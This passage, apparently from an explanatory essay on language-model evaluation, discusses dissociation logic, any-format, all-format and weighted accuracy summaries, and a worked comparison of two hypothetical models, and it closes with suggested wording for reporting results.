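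A more serious objection is that a record of past behaviour doesn't explain why a model passed or failed. If a model passes in four formats and fails in a fifth, the record alone gives no reason to expect success or failure in a sixth. The practical reply is to keep testing, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations, with repeated tests as the conditions of use change. This helps with gradual change, but a model may still fail unexpectedly in a new format. The competence view can help here, because a tester who knows that long answers caused a failure can predict trouble in other formats that need long answers.

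If reruns confirm that a model solves an item in one format and fails it in another, the model does not solve that item reliably across formats. Showing that it *cannot* solve the item in the failing format requires more evidence, such as repeated failures after the tester has removed the likely obstacles.

### Do two-way violations show separate mechanisms?

A model often solves some problems only in format A and others only in format B. This might suggest that the model has a separate mechanism for each format. Neuropsychologists have long drawn a similar inference from patients with brain damage.

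Suppose one patient understands speech but can't read. Reading might be harder, so that moderate damage to a single language process affects it first. But if a second patient can read but doesn't understand speech, difficulty can't explain both cases. Researchers took such a pair, known as a *double dissociation*, as evidence of two separate processes.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a double dissociation does not establish two separate processes, because a single process can produce the same pattern. In experiments, a dissociation often means that a change affects one task but not another. Suppose a model has one ability, with a strength from 0 to 1. Success in format A rises steadily and reaches 100% at a strength of 0.5, while success in format B only starts to rise at 0.5. Changing the strength within the lower half of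 the range then affects only format A, and changing it within the upper half affects only format B.

| Condition | Strength | Success in A | Success in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| With a hint | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| With a hint and more reasoning time | 0.8 | 100% | 60% |

The hint and the extra time both raise the same ability, even though the hint seems to help only in A and the extra time only in B. The hint made no visible difference in B because B was too hard, and the extra time couldn't improve performance in A because it was already perfect. A researcher who missed this might conclude that the two act on different mechanisms.

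Two-way violations, where the model solves some items only in format A and others only in format B, are harder to explain with a single ability. Suppose the model solves an item in A whenever its strength on that item exceeds 0.4, and in B whenever it exceeds 0.6. It would then solve in A every item it solves in B. If violations in both directions persist over many reruns, a single ability with fixed thresholds cannot explain them.

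However, a model with only one way of reasoning could still produce these violations. One scheduling problem may require a long timetable, which the model garbles when writing it out but recognises in a list of options. Another may have a short answer but a tempting wrong option. The model would solve the first only as multiple choice and the second only as a free answer, even if it worked out both schedules in the same way. The violations would show that the problems differ in at least two ways that affect the model's success, but not that the model has two mechanisms for scheduling.

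Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called *reversed association*. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a pattern in which two scores move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. For example:

| Type of problem | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| One step, short answer | 90% | 80% |
| Two steps, short answer | 60% | 50% |
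| Two steps, long answer | 40% | 70% |

Both scores fall from the first row to the second, but from the second row to the third, one falls and the other rises. A single process can't produce this pattern if strengthening it always raises or always lowers each score, because the two scores would then always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions.

Even this does not show that the processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process adds *p* to a score and a second, tied to the first, subtracts *p*². The total, *p* − *p*², rises until *p* is 0.5 and then falls. Longer reasoning might work like this if it gives a model more chances both to find the method and to make a slip. A single setting would then control both processes.

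Experiments on language models seldom meet the stricter test. For example, on ConceptARC, o3 did better at grids than at rules when given digits, but better at rules than at grids when given images. Both scores were lower with images, however, so a single process could account for the change. Looking inside a model gives better evidence for separate mechanisms. Coda-Forno and colleagues did this and found little connection between a fact and its reverse.

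### Which summary suits which decision?

People choosing or regulating a model usually have a narrower question than whether it reasons. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises matching the statistic to the purpose. It suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and notes that how results are combined for each item changes what the test measures.

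For dangerous capabilities, the relevant figure is the share of items the model solves in at least one format. An attacker can try many formats and can often check the result, for example by running the code, so one format that works may be enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such successes as a lower bound on what a model can do, but warns that they may not carry over to other contexts.

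Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use best-case testing as an early warning. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. They caution that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. But it shows that app stores should prepare for agents submitting apps in large numbers.

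A tester who uses only one format may miss such abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by the evaluation group METR, in which changing the way testers drew out a model's abilities made a much larger difference than changing the model version. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, but did not test, that relying on multiple-choice tests will misstate the risks from knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

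By contrast, a company that connects a model to an unattended inbox doesn't know how customers will phrase their requests, and nobody will check the replies. It needs to know the share of items the model solves in *all* tested formats, because it can expect the model to handle those items in any of these formats. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters more as an agent becomes more autonomous. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

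Any-format and all-format scores both depend on how many formats the tester tries. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how quickly the gap between them grows, using different wordings of the same requests. Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, had an average score of 29.2 with one wording. With two wordings, its best result for each request averaged 37.3 and its worst averaged 21.0. With eleven, the averages were 54.9 and 9.4. Repeated runs also widen the gap. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same formats, with the same number of runs in each.

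To forecast ordinary performance, the evaluator needs to average the model's success rates across formats, weighted by how often each format is expected to be used. If a share *w* of requests arrives in a given format, and the model succeeds on a share *s* of items in that format, the forecast is the sum of *w* × *s* over all formats. The evaluator can estimate the weights from records of real requests.

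*State of What Art?* (2024) also argues that different uses need different measures, based on tests of older models with many wordings of each instruction. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first with 0.74 on its best wording, but it averaged 0.17 over all wordings. A developer who writes one fixed prompt can use the best wording, while one whose customers write their own prompts should expect a score closer to the average.

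Accuracy under the best single wording is measured with the same wording for every item, whereas success in any format counts an item as solved if the model solves it in at least one format.

### Two models, different rankings

Suppose two models each attempt 100 items as free-answer questions, as multiple choice with ten options and as workplace tasks.

| Formats in which the item was solved | Model X | Model Y |
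|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 50 |
| Free answer and multiple choice | 25 | 5 |
| Free answer and workplace task | 0 | 5 |
| Free answer only | 15 | 0 |
| Multiple choice only | 10 | 5 |
| Workplace task only | 10 | 0 |
| None | 10 | 35 |

Model X solves 70% of the items as free answers, 65% as multiple choice and 40% as workplace tasks. Model Y solves 60%, 60% and 55%. Both have a plain average of 58.3%, but they differ on the other summaries. In the table below, the tutoring site receives 60% free-answer questions, 30% multiple choice and 10% workplace tasks. For the office assistant, the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%.

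| Summary | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one format | 90% | 65% |
| Solved in all three formats | 30% | 50% |
| Weighted for the tutoring site | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| Weighted for the office assistant | 48.5% | 56.5% |

An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should worry more about Model X, but a company that needs a model to handle its inbox unattended should prefer Model Y. For ordinary use, the choice depends on the mix of requests. If multiple-choice questions stay at 10% of requests, Model Y is forecast to perform better once workplace tasks make up more than 38%.

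Guessing inflates the any-format scores a little. Model X failed 20 items in every format except multiple choice, and blind guessing among ten options would get about two of them right. Model Y failed 40 items in this way, and guessing would get about four right, nearly as many as the five it solved only as multiple choice. Model X would still be well ahead without these lucky guesses. Chance failures lower the all-format scores, since one slip in any format removes an item.

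### How to word the results

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. It tested a deliberately simple way of giving models more computation and describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by several members of Rabanser's group to draft US guidance on testing, recommends that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of a reliable ability and should say whether they expect a person to check the model's work.

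The following wordings use the numbers for Models X and Y, the hints from the print-shop example and two further invented results.

| Result | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Success in at least one format | "Model X solved 90 of 100 items in at least one of three formats, about two of them probably by guessing. Other prompts or tools might reveal more." |
| No success in any format | "The model failed all 60 attempts at this item, 20 in each format. A success rate above 5% is unlikely under these conditions, but we can't rule out success with other prompts or tools." |
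| Success in all formats | "Model Y solved 50 of 100 items in all three formats, with one run of each. We have not measured how often it would do so again, or tested other formats." |
| Weighted average | "We expect Model Y to succeed on about 57% of the office assistant's requests if 70% of them are workplace tasks. A different mix would change this figure." |
| A difference that persists over reruns | "The model solved this item in 20 of 20 free-answer runs and 3 of 20 multiple-choice runs. The format makes a difference, but we have not established why." |
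| A failure that a hint removes | "The model wrote a good reply in 15 of 20 runs when the prompt mentioned the cleaning, and in 4 of 20 when it did not. It can often solve the problem, but users should not rely on it to remember the cleaning." |
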